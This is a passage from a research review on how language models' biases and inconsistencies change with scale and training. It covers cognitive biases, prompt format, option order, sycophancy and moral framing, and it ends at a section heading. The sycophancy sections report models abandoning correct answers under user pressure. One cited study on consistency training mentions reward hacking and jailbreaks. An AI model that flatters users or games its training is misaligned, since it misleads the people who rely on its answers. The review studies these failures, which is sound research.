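The most direct evidence on where language models' cognitive biases come from is an experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025). They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models, and call this method cross-tuning. Models that share a base model should have similar biases if the biases come from pretraining, whereas the similarity should be between models that share a dataset if the biases come from the instruction data.

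The researchers tested 32 biases. Thirty came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which used tests set in 200 management scenarios and found each bias in at least some of 20 models. Most tests compare a neutral prompt with one that contains irrelevant information. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of a resource to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. A score of 0 means no systematic difference, and positive scores up to 1 mean a bias in the same direction as in humans.

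Models that shared a base model had more similar bias patterns than models that shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. The framing effect, for example, had an average score of 0.52 and 0.47 in OLMo with the two sets of instruction data, but 0.11 and 0.13 in T5. The researchers found the same pattern in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other teams had fine-tuned.

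The groups still overlap a lot at a silhouette score of 0.104, and the random seed strongly affected some biases. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on preference for the status quo. The researchers also used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The original Flan version of T5 scored 0.44 on the framing effect, four times the average of their own copies. More extensive fine-tuning may therefore change biases more than the experiment suggests.

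The base models themselves showed almost no bias on the tests for which Itzhak and colleagues compare scores before and after fine-tuning. These figures are for the original fine-tuned models:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by believability | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
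| Judging invalid arguments by believability | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

This appears to contradict the prediction that base models already have the biases and later training removes them. Itzhak and colleagues reconcile it with their conclusion by distinguishing latent bias, an internal pattern that a model acquires during pretraining, from observed bias, the expression of that pattern in its answers. In their account, pretraining creates the latent bias and fine-tuning makes it show in the answers.

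They assume that latent bias exists without measuring it. The low base scores don't rule it out, because a model that picks options almost at random will show no bias, whatever it learned from its training text. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the OLMo base model scored 28.6% and T5 scored 23.0%, so neither could really answer multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning. Comparing the probabilities that base models give to ordinary continuations of a sentence would be a better test for latent bias.

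A bias can come from pretraining without coming from human behaviour, which is a bigger problem for the imitation explanation. Both models learned from human text, so imitation should have given both of them human biases. But OLMo's bias was the opposite of the human one on certain outcomes and valid arguments, and most of its cross-tuned copies kept this reversed bias. The two base models differ in size, design and training text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ.

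Human-like biases were still more common than reversed ones. In the published averages for OLMo with Tulu-2, 10 of the 32 biases scored more than 0.05 in the human direction, five scored more than 0.05 in the opposite direction, and 17 were closer to zero. For T5 with Flan, the counts were 14, four and 14. The models therefore showed little sign of many biases that are well known in people.

### Whether biases shrink with size

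Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight cognitive biases in 45 models, using scenarios written with psychologists. The Qwen2.5 family offers the widest comparison of sizes. The table gives the share of answers that showed the bias:

| Size | Availability | Framing | Representativeness | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 35.5% | 70.4% | 57.2% | 57.3% |
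| 1.5B | 50.7% | 86.8% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| 3B | 31.8% | 65.2% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| 7B | 20.1% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 38.9% |
| 14B | 7.1% | 63.5% | 60.9% | 33.7% |
| 32B | 4.8% | 39.8% | 59.9% | 30.6% |
| 72B | 2.0% | 44.2% | 59.5% | 30.6% |

Availability bias means judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, such as deciding that flying is dangerous after hearing about a crash. It almost disappears in the largest models. Average bias also falls with model size, including in the Llama and Gemma 3 families, but in Qwen2.5 it stops falling at 32 billion parameters. The decline may be larger than it looks, because irrelevant answers were counted as unbiased and small models probably gave more of them.

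The biases that shrink tend to be those tested with questions that have a correct answer. In one framing example, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, and a model can work that out by subtraction. Better arithmetic may therefore explain part of the improvement on framing. A model could pass this test and still respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", which are equivalent.

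Representativeness bias, or judging by resemblance to a stereotype, did not decrease as models grew larger. One question describes a casually dressed man and a formally dressed one, and asks which is more likely to be a photographer. The only answer scored as unbiased is "either". But clothes are some evidence of a person's job, so a model with accurate statistics might reasonably choose the casually dressed man. The lack of improvement could mean that larger models still copy a human error, or that the test penalises them for a sensible guess.

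Training models to reason before answering reduced framing bias much more than increasing their size did. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gave the biased answer 17.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Qwen2.5 at the same size. Knipper and colleagues found no comparable reduction in the other biases.

These results count against the prediction that copied biases persist or grow with scale, but they don't separate the effect of scale from that of post-training. The Gemma models were instruction-tuned, and the study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions. Larger models may have benefited more from the same post-training.

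### How closely the biases match human ones

A study of legal judgments allows a more direct comparison with people. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both passages in one order or the other. In some trials, they also gave a rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

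| | Innocence last | Guilt last | Difference | Difference with an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Both models and people gave more weight to whatever came last, and rating the case halfway through increased this effect in all of them. But GPT-4o's order effect was larger than the human one in the simpler condition, and GPT-5.2's was much smaller. If newer models were becoming better imitators, the difference should have moved towards 0.84 and stayed there. (The two models differ in far more than size, though.)

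The halfway rating pushed people's final ratings towards whichever side came last, but it raised GPT-4o's guilt ratings in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern. Asking GPT-4o to act as a legal expert, reason carefully or prepare to justify its rating did not eliminate the order effect.

The models favour recent evidence, as people do, but this doesn't prove that the models copied a human bias. Psychologists have suggested that people favour recent evidence partly because they remember it better, whereas a model has the whole case in its input. Writers often save what they consider the decisive point for the end. A model could therefore learn that the last passage is a good clue to the writer's conclusion, even if the order of the evidence wouldn't change any writer's mind.

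Language models show a bias on survey questions that seems too large to have been copied from human text. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B multiple-choice opinion questions, and the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time, compared with the 36.8% expected from random choice. Huang and colleagues did not ask people these questions, but if people answered this way, opinion polls would mostly measure the order of the options. The models always gave their most likely answer, which can turn a slight preference for the first option into a very frequent choice. Even so, a perfect imitator would do this only if most people chose the first option on most questions. Huang and colleagues classify the bias as one that comes from training, particularly post-training. Dentella and colleagues also note that some biases, such as yes-no bias, appear only in language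 models.

The prediction about direction therefore holds for many biases, but the one about size mostly fails. It is still uncertain whether base models already have the biases, because the cross-tuning experiment tested models that could hardly answer multiple-choice questions. The prediction that only later training removes them is too strong, because TruthfulQA scores seem to rise with model size even in base models, and fine-tuning made some biases stronger. Imitation may explain why a model shares a human bias on a particular question, but it does not reliably predict whether a larger model will be less biased.

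## How well each explanation sorts the past cases

So far, each explanation has mostly been tested on the cases that suggested it. The table below applies all three to the same five cases. "Fades" means that the failure should become rarer as models grow, and "persists" means that it should not.

| Case | Training signal | Surface versus storage | Imitation | Observed in direct answers | Observed with thinking |
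|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Fades | Fades | Fades, unless people's beliefs vary with their wording | Rarer in larger models, not gone | Mixed |
| Negation | Fades, but late | Fades | Fades | Rarer in larger models, sometimes after getting worse; not gone | Much rarer in the few tests |
| Reversal | Persists for facts seen in one order | Persists | Fades | Persists for invented facts; smaller gap for real ones | Gap nearly closes for real facts |
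| Two-step composition | Persists for facts that training never combined | No clear prediction | Fades | Persists for invented facts; shrinks for real ones | Mostly gone for invented facts; smaller for real ones |
| Imitative falsehoods | Persists | No clear prediction | Persists or grows | Grew with size in 2021, shrinks in later models | No clean comparison |

All three explanations predict that paraphrase and negation errors fade with scale, so those two rows don't help us choose between them. The training-signal explanation is right about reversal and two-step questions. It is wrong about falsehoods, because next-token training rewards a model for repeating common misconceptions, yet larger models now seem to repeat fewer of them. The surface-versus-storage explanation is right about reversal but predicts little about the last two rows. The imitation explanation does worst. People rarely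 fail to reverse or combine facts they know, so imitation doesn't explain why models keep failing at both.

### Prompt format

A quiz might label its options "A." in one prompt and "(A)" in another. The right answer is the same, and the web contains quizzes in both formats, so the training-signal explanation predicts that models become less sensitive to format as they grow, starting with the most common formats. The surface-versus-storage explanation also predicts a decline, because a bracket is a very shallow cue. The imitation explanation generally predicts one too, because people rarely change their answers because of a bracket. The exception is a badly formatted quiz, which might come from a careless author, so a very good predictor would give it worse answers.

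For text questions, the decline in sensitivity to format is fairly clear. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Within each series, larger models were less sensitive to these changes, and almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. The same trends appeared on open-ended tasks and with reworded instructions.

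Their measure picks up changes that may not show in the final answer. They masked every combination of words in a question to calculate how much each group of words jointly adds to the score for the right answer, then compared these contributions between formats. On a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, the model switched from the right option to a wrong one when "Answers" became "ANSWERS". The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

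The resulting sensitivity score ranges from 0 to 2. The steadiest of the 50 models, Qwen2.5's 72-billion-parameter assistant, scored 1.27, and the least steady scored 1.75. Larger size mostly steadied the contributions of small groups of words, while those of large groups stayed unstable. These scores suggest that scale leaves much of the instability in place, especially in the more complicated relations that a question about "not" depends on. They don't mean that the models usually change their answers, because a contribution can change without changing the answer.

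Other studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to the prompt. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, put questions about images into 48 formats and controlled for the order of the options. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 81.7% at 7 billion parameters, but only from 78.9% to 81.5% at 32 billion. In Gemma 3 the range widened, from 32.3–36.3% at 4 billion to 41.8–47.7% at 27 billion. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites an older result for Llama 2 chat models, in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive to the prompt than eight open models.

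Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. A model's accuracy can't vary much between formats if it is close to guessing in all of them, and the small Gemma model averaged 34%, which may be close to guessing. The larger one was more accurate in all 48 formats. A range of accuracies also misses changes in individual answers when as many become right as become wrong, which Qin and colleagues' measure would detect.

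Model families also differ because they split text into tokens differently. Some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt even though the model has to answer with it. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models with such tokenisers often lost accuracy in those formats. Gemma 3's tokeniser always kept the letter separate, and Gemma 3 varied least in their main comparison. Adding parameters doesn't change the tokeniser, so this source of sensitivity need not shrink with size.

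The task matters most for *Promptception*, whose 61 prompts vary much more than formatting. One tells the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes, and another suggests a 25% chance that option A is correct. A model that follows instructions well should answer those prompts differently, so some of the commercial models' sensitivity may come from their ability to follow instructions. The study tested one model family, InternVL2.5, at three sizes. On the study's single-image benchmark, the average score across prompts (excluding the extremes) was below the simplest prompt's score by 6.4 points at 1 billion parameters, 0.9 at 8 billion and 1.3 at 38 billion.

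Sensitivity to trivial formatting probably falls as text models get larger, but not to zero. For images, the results seem to depend heavily on the model family. All three explanations predicted a decline, so this case supports them without favouring any.

### Option order on factual questions

A model that answers "A" whatever option A contains will usually be wrong, so training on quiz text discourages the habit. But when a model doesn't know the answer, it can lower its loss by matching its probabilities to how often each letter is correct, for example by giving C 30% if C is the answer to 30% of the four-option questions in the training text. The training-signal explanation therefore predicts that order effects will shrink as models learn more but persist on questions where they are unsure. The other two explanations predict a more general decline, because a preference for a letter is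 a shallow cue and people who know the answer to a factual question rarely change it when the options move.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once per rotation of its options, so every option appeared once in every position, and counted a flip if the chosen option ever changed. For example, when they asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off, it picked A in all four rotations, although A was "heat" in only one of them.

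Accuracy limits flips here too. Every question that flips includes at least one wrong answer, so with K options and accuracy A, the flip rate can't exceed

K(1 − A).

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Across models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), and for accurate models this limit can account for the relationship. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results with accuracy of 75% or less, where the limit allows any flip rate.

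Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. This held even among questions the model got wrong in every order, so the pattern doesn't just reflect inaccurate models flipping more. The changing answers also leaned towards the letters the model generally favoured. These findings fit the training-signal explanation, although Ok and colleagues note that the associations they observed don't establish what causes the flips. The evidence on size is also indirect. Accuracy usually rises with size, and flips become rarer as accuracy rises. Post-trained models usually flipped less than their base versions.

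In some recent commercial models, order has almost stopped mattering. The researchers gave three GPT models questions from MMLU, asked for a one-letter reply, and compared reordering the options with simply asking again:

| Model | Answers changed when asked again | Answers changed when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

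GPT-6 Luna was the only model with a difference larger than chance would explain. Most of its 21% is ordinary run-to-run variation, but without the first column it would look like a serious order bias.

Thinking can make a model less consistent. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped the two options in questions about social groups and found that a 9-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 40–67% of them with thinking on, depending on the category, and on 18–27% with thinking off. None of the three explanations predicts this result, though it may not carry over to factual quizzes because the questions come from a test of social bias.

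### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or changing an answer to suit the user, distinguishes the explanations better. A model might repeat a false answer just because the user's message contains it, as BERT answered "talk" after the stray word "Talk?". If so, sycophancy is a surface failure and should fade with size, even in base models. Under the imitation explanation, it should grow with size, because people often give in to experts and confident speakers, and a better predictor should copy that. Under the training-signal explanation, size alone should make little difference to base models, because next-token training doesn't penalise giving in. In assistants, the trend should depend on whether post-training rewards accuracy or agreement.

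*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) cites an early finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that sycophancy increased with model size. More recent results on factual questions mostly show a decline, at least in assistants.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, on questions that each model could already answer. Each prompt offered the true answer and a plausible false one, and most versions included an endorsement of the false one. Across all models, an expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers. An endorsement from a user who was very sure flipped 47%, and one from a user who was very unsure flipped 17%. Social details without an endorsement, such as the user being a professor, flipped fewer than 1%.

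Larger instruction-tuned models flipped less often, whether the questions were easy or hard for them. Base models showed no significant trend with size. The training-signal explanation predicts this difference, but the surface-versus-storage explanation does not.

Flip rates hide some of what changes, however. De Marez and colleagues define a model's truth margin as

log P(true answer) − log P(false answer),

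and a flip happens when pressure from the user takes the margin below zero. Suppose the pressure lowers it by 3. A model that was 90% sure of the truth starts at log 9 ≈ 2.2 and flips, while a model that was 99% sure starts at about 4.6 and doesn't. The pressure affects both equally, but only one changes its answer.

Larger base models had wider margins than smaller ones, but pressure also moved them slightly more. On the same questions, the largest base model in each family favoured the truth more strongly after pressure than the smallest did in 81% of cases. Base models therefore did improve with size even though their flip rate stayed flat, which weakens the evidence against the surface explanation. In instruction-tuned models, margins widened faster with size, and pressure moved the larger models less.

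Post-training had mixed effects. On identical questions, instruction tuning cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, mostly by widening the margin. The benefit was consistent above 7 billion parameters, but some smaller models became much more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment training made sycophancy worse, while scale and training for reasoning strengthened resistance. The training-signal explanation fits all these findings because it allows post-training to help or hurt, but this also makes it harder to refute.

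The trend is less tidy when the user objects after the model has answered. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, did this with trivia questions and eight post-trained models:

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% |
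| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen model gave in about as rarely as the 7-billion-parameter one, so the left column rises and then falls. The right column rises throughout, presumably because larger models more often have learned the answer they missed the first time. Small differences between rows mean little, because about one verdict in ten changed when the researchers reran one model with less precise arithmetic.

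Two other studies support the decline with size. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size among small open models that scored fantasy characters from images. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance generally rose with size across five Qwen models. But two 4-billion-parameter models from successive generations scored 13.1 and 6.4 on the paper's measure of resistance, a larger gap than between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Size can't explain that gap, but a change in training could.

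Personal advice is a different kind of test because there may be no factual answer for a model to defend. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presented nine open models with the same situations under different social cues. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so. But on open-ended requests for advice, sycophancy was generally high under most cues, so a model can be sycophantic without being inconsistent.

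### Adding the missing signal

If these failures persist because training doesn't penalise them, training a model to ignore format, option order or the user's opinion should reduce them. *Position* (2026) argues for this kind of training and treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance. The loss penalises the model for changing its answer when only the user's stated preference has changed.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) applied this idea to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training it to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question, as it would without the cue. Matching the model's outputs across the two kinds of prompt reduced sycophancy as well as matching its internal activations did. For option order, *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier trained on shuffled options still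 changed 2.3–2.8% of its answers when only the order changed.

Sensitivity to wording has been harder to fix. Sadrieh trained four models from two families on several phrasings of each instruction. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions, and averaging the updates in the usual way shrank them by about a fifth. Two methods that resolve these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example with little loss of accuracy, but only when training adjusted all of the model's parameters.

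Sadrieh also added the missing term directly, penalizing the model whenever its outputs differed between phrasings. This did not reliably reduce the variation, because the consistency it produced on the training tasks did not carry over to the test tasks. The result fits poorly with a simple training-signal explanation. A term in the loss may have little effect if the updates cancel out, or if the model learns consistency only for the material it trains on.

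The content of the signal matters too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), methods that rewarded consistency reliably suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task) but amplified sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that sycophancy is itself consistent. If a model sides with the user every time, rewarding agreement among its answers rewards siding with the user. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by taking the target answer from a prompt without the cue.

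Even a well-chosen training target can teach a model to ignore cues it should follow. A user's objection is sometimes correct, and Aamir and Bin Adil's largest Qwen model fixed 22.9% of its wrong answers after an objection. A model that learned to ignore all objections would lose those corrections. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports this kind of problem, in which models follow cues less without learning which ones to follow.

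The training experiments support the training-signal explanation less than their success rate suggests, because neither of the other explanations implies that targeted training should fail. The experiments are mainly useful for showing that a signal has to reach the right behaviour and carry over to new material.

### What eight cases can settle

Four of the eight cases distinguish between the explanations: reversal, two-step questions, falsehoods, and sycophancy in base models. The training-signal explanation does best on these four, getting all but falsehoods right. The surface-versus-storage explanation gets reversal right and sycophancy probably wrong, and makes no clear prediction about the other two. The imitation explanation gets only sycophancy right.

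A simpler rule, that larger models get better at everything, also does well. It is broadly right about paraphrase, negation, falsehoods, format and option order, and about factual sycophancy in assistants. The training-signal explanation does better only on reversal, invented facts that training never combined, and base models under social pressure.

Getting three out of four cases right is weak evidence. If "fades" or "persists" were picked at random for each explanation in each of the four cases, at least one of the three explanations would get three or more right about two times in three. The cases also aren't independent, since reversal and two-step failures both involve facts that the training text never presented in the form the question needs. They aren't a random sample either, because researchers tend to publish failures that surprise them. The controlled experiments on invented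 facts, in which researchers changed the training text and watched the failure appear or disappear, are much stronger evidence than the tally.

The score also depends on when the cases are scored. In the first published results, falsehoods and sycophancy both grew with model size, so the training-signal explanation would have got all four cases right and the imitation explanation two. Letting models reason in writing before they answer changes the outcomes again, especially for two-step questions. The training-signal explanation accounts for that change well, since training covers the kind of step the models write.

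All three explanations can be adjusted to fit a result. A defender can find a training signal after the fact, call a failure shallow once it has faded, or say that the model is imitating better-informed people. The predictions for the three new cases follow from the definitions, but anyone deriving them now already knows roughly how the results turned out.

The explanations also overlap. The training-signal and imitation explanations often give the same predictions, and one-way storage results largely from a missing signal, so it is natural to combine them. On the combined account, a failure fades as models grow if the training data penalises it often enough, or if the network can reach the right answer through steps learned from other material. Otherwise it persists. Human text helps determine which inconsistencies go unpenalised, and how a network stores facts determines which answers it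 can reach.

The combination accounts for several results that a strict training-signal explanation can't, including the wordings that training never rewarded separately, the question about Kevin's favourite programming language, and the looped network that answered two-step questions without any new examples. But even with the combination, the prediction about falsehoods should still count as a miss, because larger models may be better at inferring that a quiz calls for well-informed answers, but nobody measured that signal before looking at the scores.

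The condition about practised steps is risky because researchers could use it to excuse almost any result. If they specify the steps in advance, the condition rules out many results. For example, an ordinary left-to-right model that learns invented facts in only one order, from text that never leads from the description back to the name, should not be able to reverse those facts in direct answers, however many parameters it has. If simply enlarging the model made it succeed, the combined account would be wrong.

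## Whether value judgments become steadier under reframing as models grow

More factual knowledge doesn't settle what to do about the injured deer, so there is no obvious reason to expect larger models to give steadier judgments in such cases. The first step is to test whether they do.

Framing instability is a change in a model's value judgment when the presentation of a question changes but its substance does not. Researchers have tested at least five such changes: describing an outcome as the result of acting or of doing nothing, negating the question, paraphrasing it, reordering the options, and asking it in another setting, such as while the model is writing a news article. A model may be steady under some of these changes but not others, so the effect of size could also depend on the type of change.

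### Acting and doing nothing

The clearest evidence on model size comes from OMIT, the benchmark that contains the deer example. Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from an older dataset and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs like the two deer versions.

To find the hardest cases, the researchers had a smaller model answer each pair in the role of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least one philosopher favoured one outcome in both versions and another philosopher favoured the opposite outcome in both. This left 218 pairs, on which models are unusually unsteady. Eight models answered no to both versions of 30% of these pairs on average, compared with about 12% of a random sample of the rejected pairs. The rates below therefore describe difficult dilemmas and would be lower for moral questions in general.

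The models had to answer only yes or no. Answering no to both versions is omission bias, and answering yes to both is action bias.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 0.69 |
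| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 0.65 |

In all three families, the larger model had less omission bias and favoured the same outcome more often. Action bias was rare, and with size it rose in Gemma, fell in Qwen and barely changed in Llama.

A model could look steadier here just by answering no less often. Favouring the same outcome in both versions of a question takes one yes and one no, so a perfectly consistent model answers no exactly half the time. The smaller Gemma model answered no to 77% of the questions and the larger one to 63%. If a model's two answers were independent, with the same chance of a no in each version, the smaller model would be consistent on 35% of pairs and the larger one on 47%. The last column corrects for this with Cohen's kappa, computed from the published rates. Kappa also rises with model size in every family,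 so the larger models' answers depended more on the outcome, in addition to being no less often.

Lee and colleagues decline to call this a scaling law, because the larger models may also differ in their training data and post-training. They tested only two sizes per family, and all six models had been post-trained. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, where the margins of error for the two omission rates just touch.

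The pattern is less clear across model families. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had an omission rate of 6.0%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17.9% and GLM-4.6 had 25.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered no to both versions of only 6.3% of pairs, but yes to both versions of 22.7%. It was less consistent overall than Llama 3.1 70B, despite its lower omission bias.

Scale has reduced this inconsistency but not removed it, by the standard used for the earlier cases. Even Llama 3.1 70B favoured different outcomes on about 16% of the pairs.

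Prompting the eight models to think step by step cut their average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0% but raised their average action bias from 6.2% to 14.3%, so the share of consistent pairs rose by only 8 points, to 71.7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, that share fell from 84.4% to 74.8%.

Two prompts that began by asking for a tentative answer increased average omission bias. One then asked for the best case for the opposite answer and a final decision, which raised the bias to 40.4%. The other then had the model imagine the reversed version of the dilemma, which raised it to 56.7%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction uses further reasoning to defend that choice, which would explain both increases. Asking the model to start by stating a general moral principle lowered average omission bias to 20.7%, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 49.1% to 89.6%.

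The larger model in each family was more consistent in all 15 comparisons across the original prompt and the four alternatives. But the prompt could matter more than size. Omission bias in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model ranged from 3.7% to 55.0% depending on the prompt.

### Negated questions and the word "no"

In every OMIT question, "no" means not acting, so a model biased toward inaction gives the same answers as one biased toward the word "no".

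Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight recent models about up to 105 short stories in six languages. They put each question in two opposite forms, such as whether a character's action was wrong and whether it was right. Every model favoured "no" in every language. On average, the models endorsed a verdict 22 percentage points less often when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite one.

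They also negated the questions, as in "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" They used a fixed rule to interpret the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply, and another language model to judge what the whole sentence asserted. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negated ones. Three automated judges then checked the conflicting replies to negated questions and agreed with the whole-sentence reading 93–96% of the time.

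The moral judgments hardly changed. When the models could reply in a free sentence, their judgments of the stories after negated and plain questions had a median correlation of 0.94. But the meaning of the opening word changed. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no", and a Japanese speaker would normally say "yes". A test that scores only the first word would therefore mistake a change in wording for a change in the model's judgment of Finn. The same ambiguity may have contributed to the very low scores on "not correct" questions described earlier.

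The form of the answer mattered less when its meaning was explicit. When models replied to plain questions, the judgments they gave by choosing a letter for a stated proposition correlated at 0.92 with those they gave in free sentences. Changing the language also had a modest effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's scores for a story differed by 0.10 on average between two languages, compared with 0.15 between two models in the same language.

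These results apply to a negation that should not change the judgment. A moral prompt can also contain one that should, such as "the company must not sell her data." Overlooking that "not" is one of the negation errors covered earlier, and steady judgments about Finn don't show that a model would avoid it.

They also don't show what model size contributes. Three of the eight models are from Anthropic, but they differ in generation as well as product tier.

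### Paraphrase

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that large language models answered value-laden questions at least as consistently as human participants, although some researchers had earlier argued that models were too inconsistent to represent any particular set of values. Their paper, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to compare a model's answers across paraphrases, related questions, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The large models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

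Base models were more consistent than their fine-tuned versions, but this may not mean that post-training makes values less stable, because the measure could favour undecided models. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, using a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With two possible answers, their measure is 0 for identical probabilities and peaks at about 0.46 when a model reverses its answer completely. If rewording a question lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45%, the model's preferred answer changes but the divergence is small. A fall from 90% to 10% changes the preferred answer too, but produces a much larger divergence. A base model that spreads its probability evenly could therefore score as very consistent without having a settled view.

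More recent models seem steady under paraphrase in at least one difficult area. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues built 50 medical dilemmas in which physicians judged both options reasonable, such as whether to keep a very premature baby on a ventilator. They reworded the phrases that expressed the competing values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and ran every version ten times on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

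At every level of rewording, fewer than 9% of answers on average differed from the model's usual answer, compared with 3% for reruns of the original text. The difference between paraphrases and reruns was not significant across all levels combined (p = 0.58). However, that test compares ranks, so it could miss a few cases that flip often, and flips did become very slightly more common with heavier rewording. Reversing the content, for example by making the patient want the other treatment, flipped 23% of answers.

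The models were this steady even though many of the cases had no agreed answer. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians. In a wider test of 12 models, the typical model still gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases, and its certainty was not related to how much the physicians disagreed. In the notation used earlier, q was close to 0 or 1 even when the physicians were split. A model's usual recommendation may still be specific to one release. The usual recommendation from the later GPT-5.6 Sol differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50 cases.

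Chandak and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their study shows that some leading models are steady under paraphrase but not how they became steady.

### Option order

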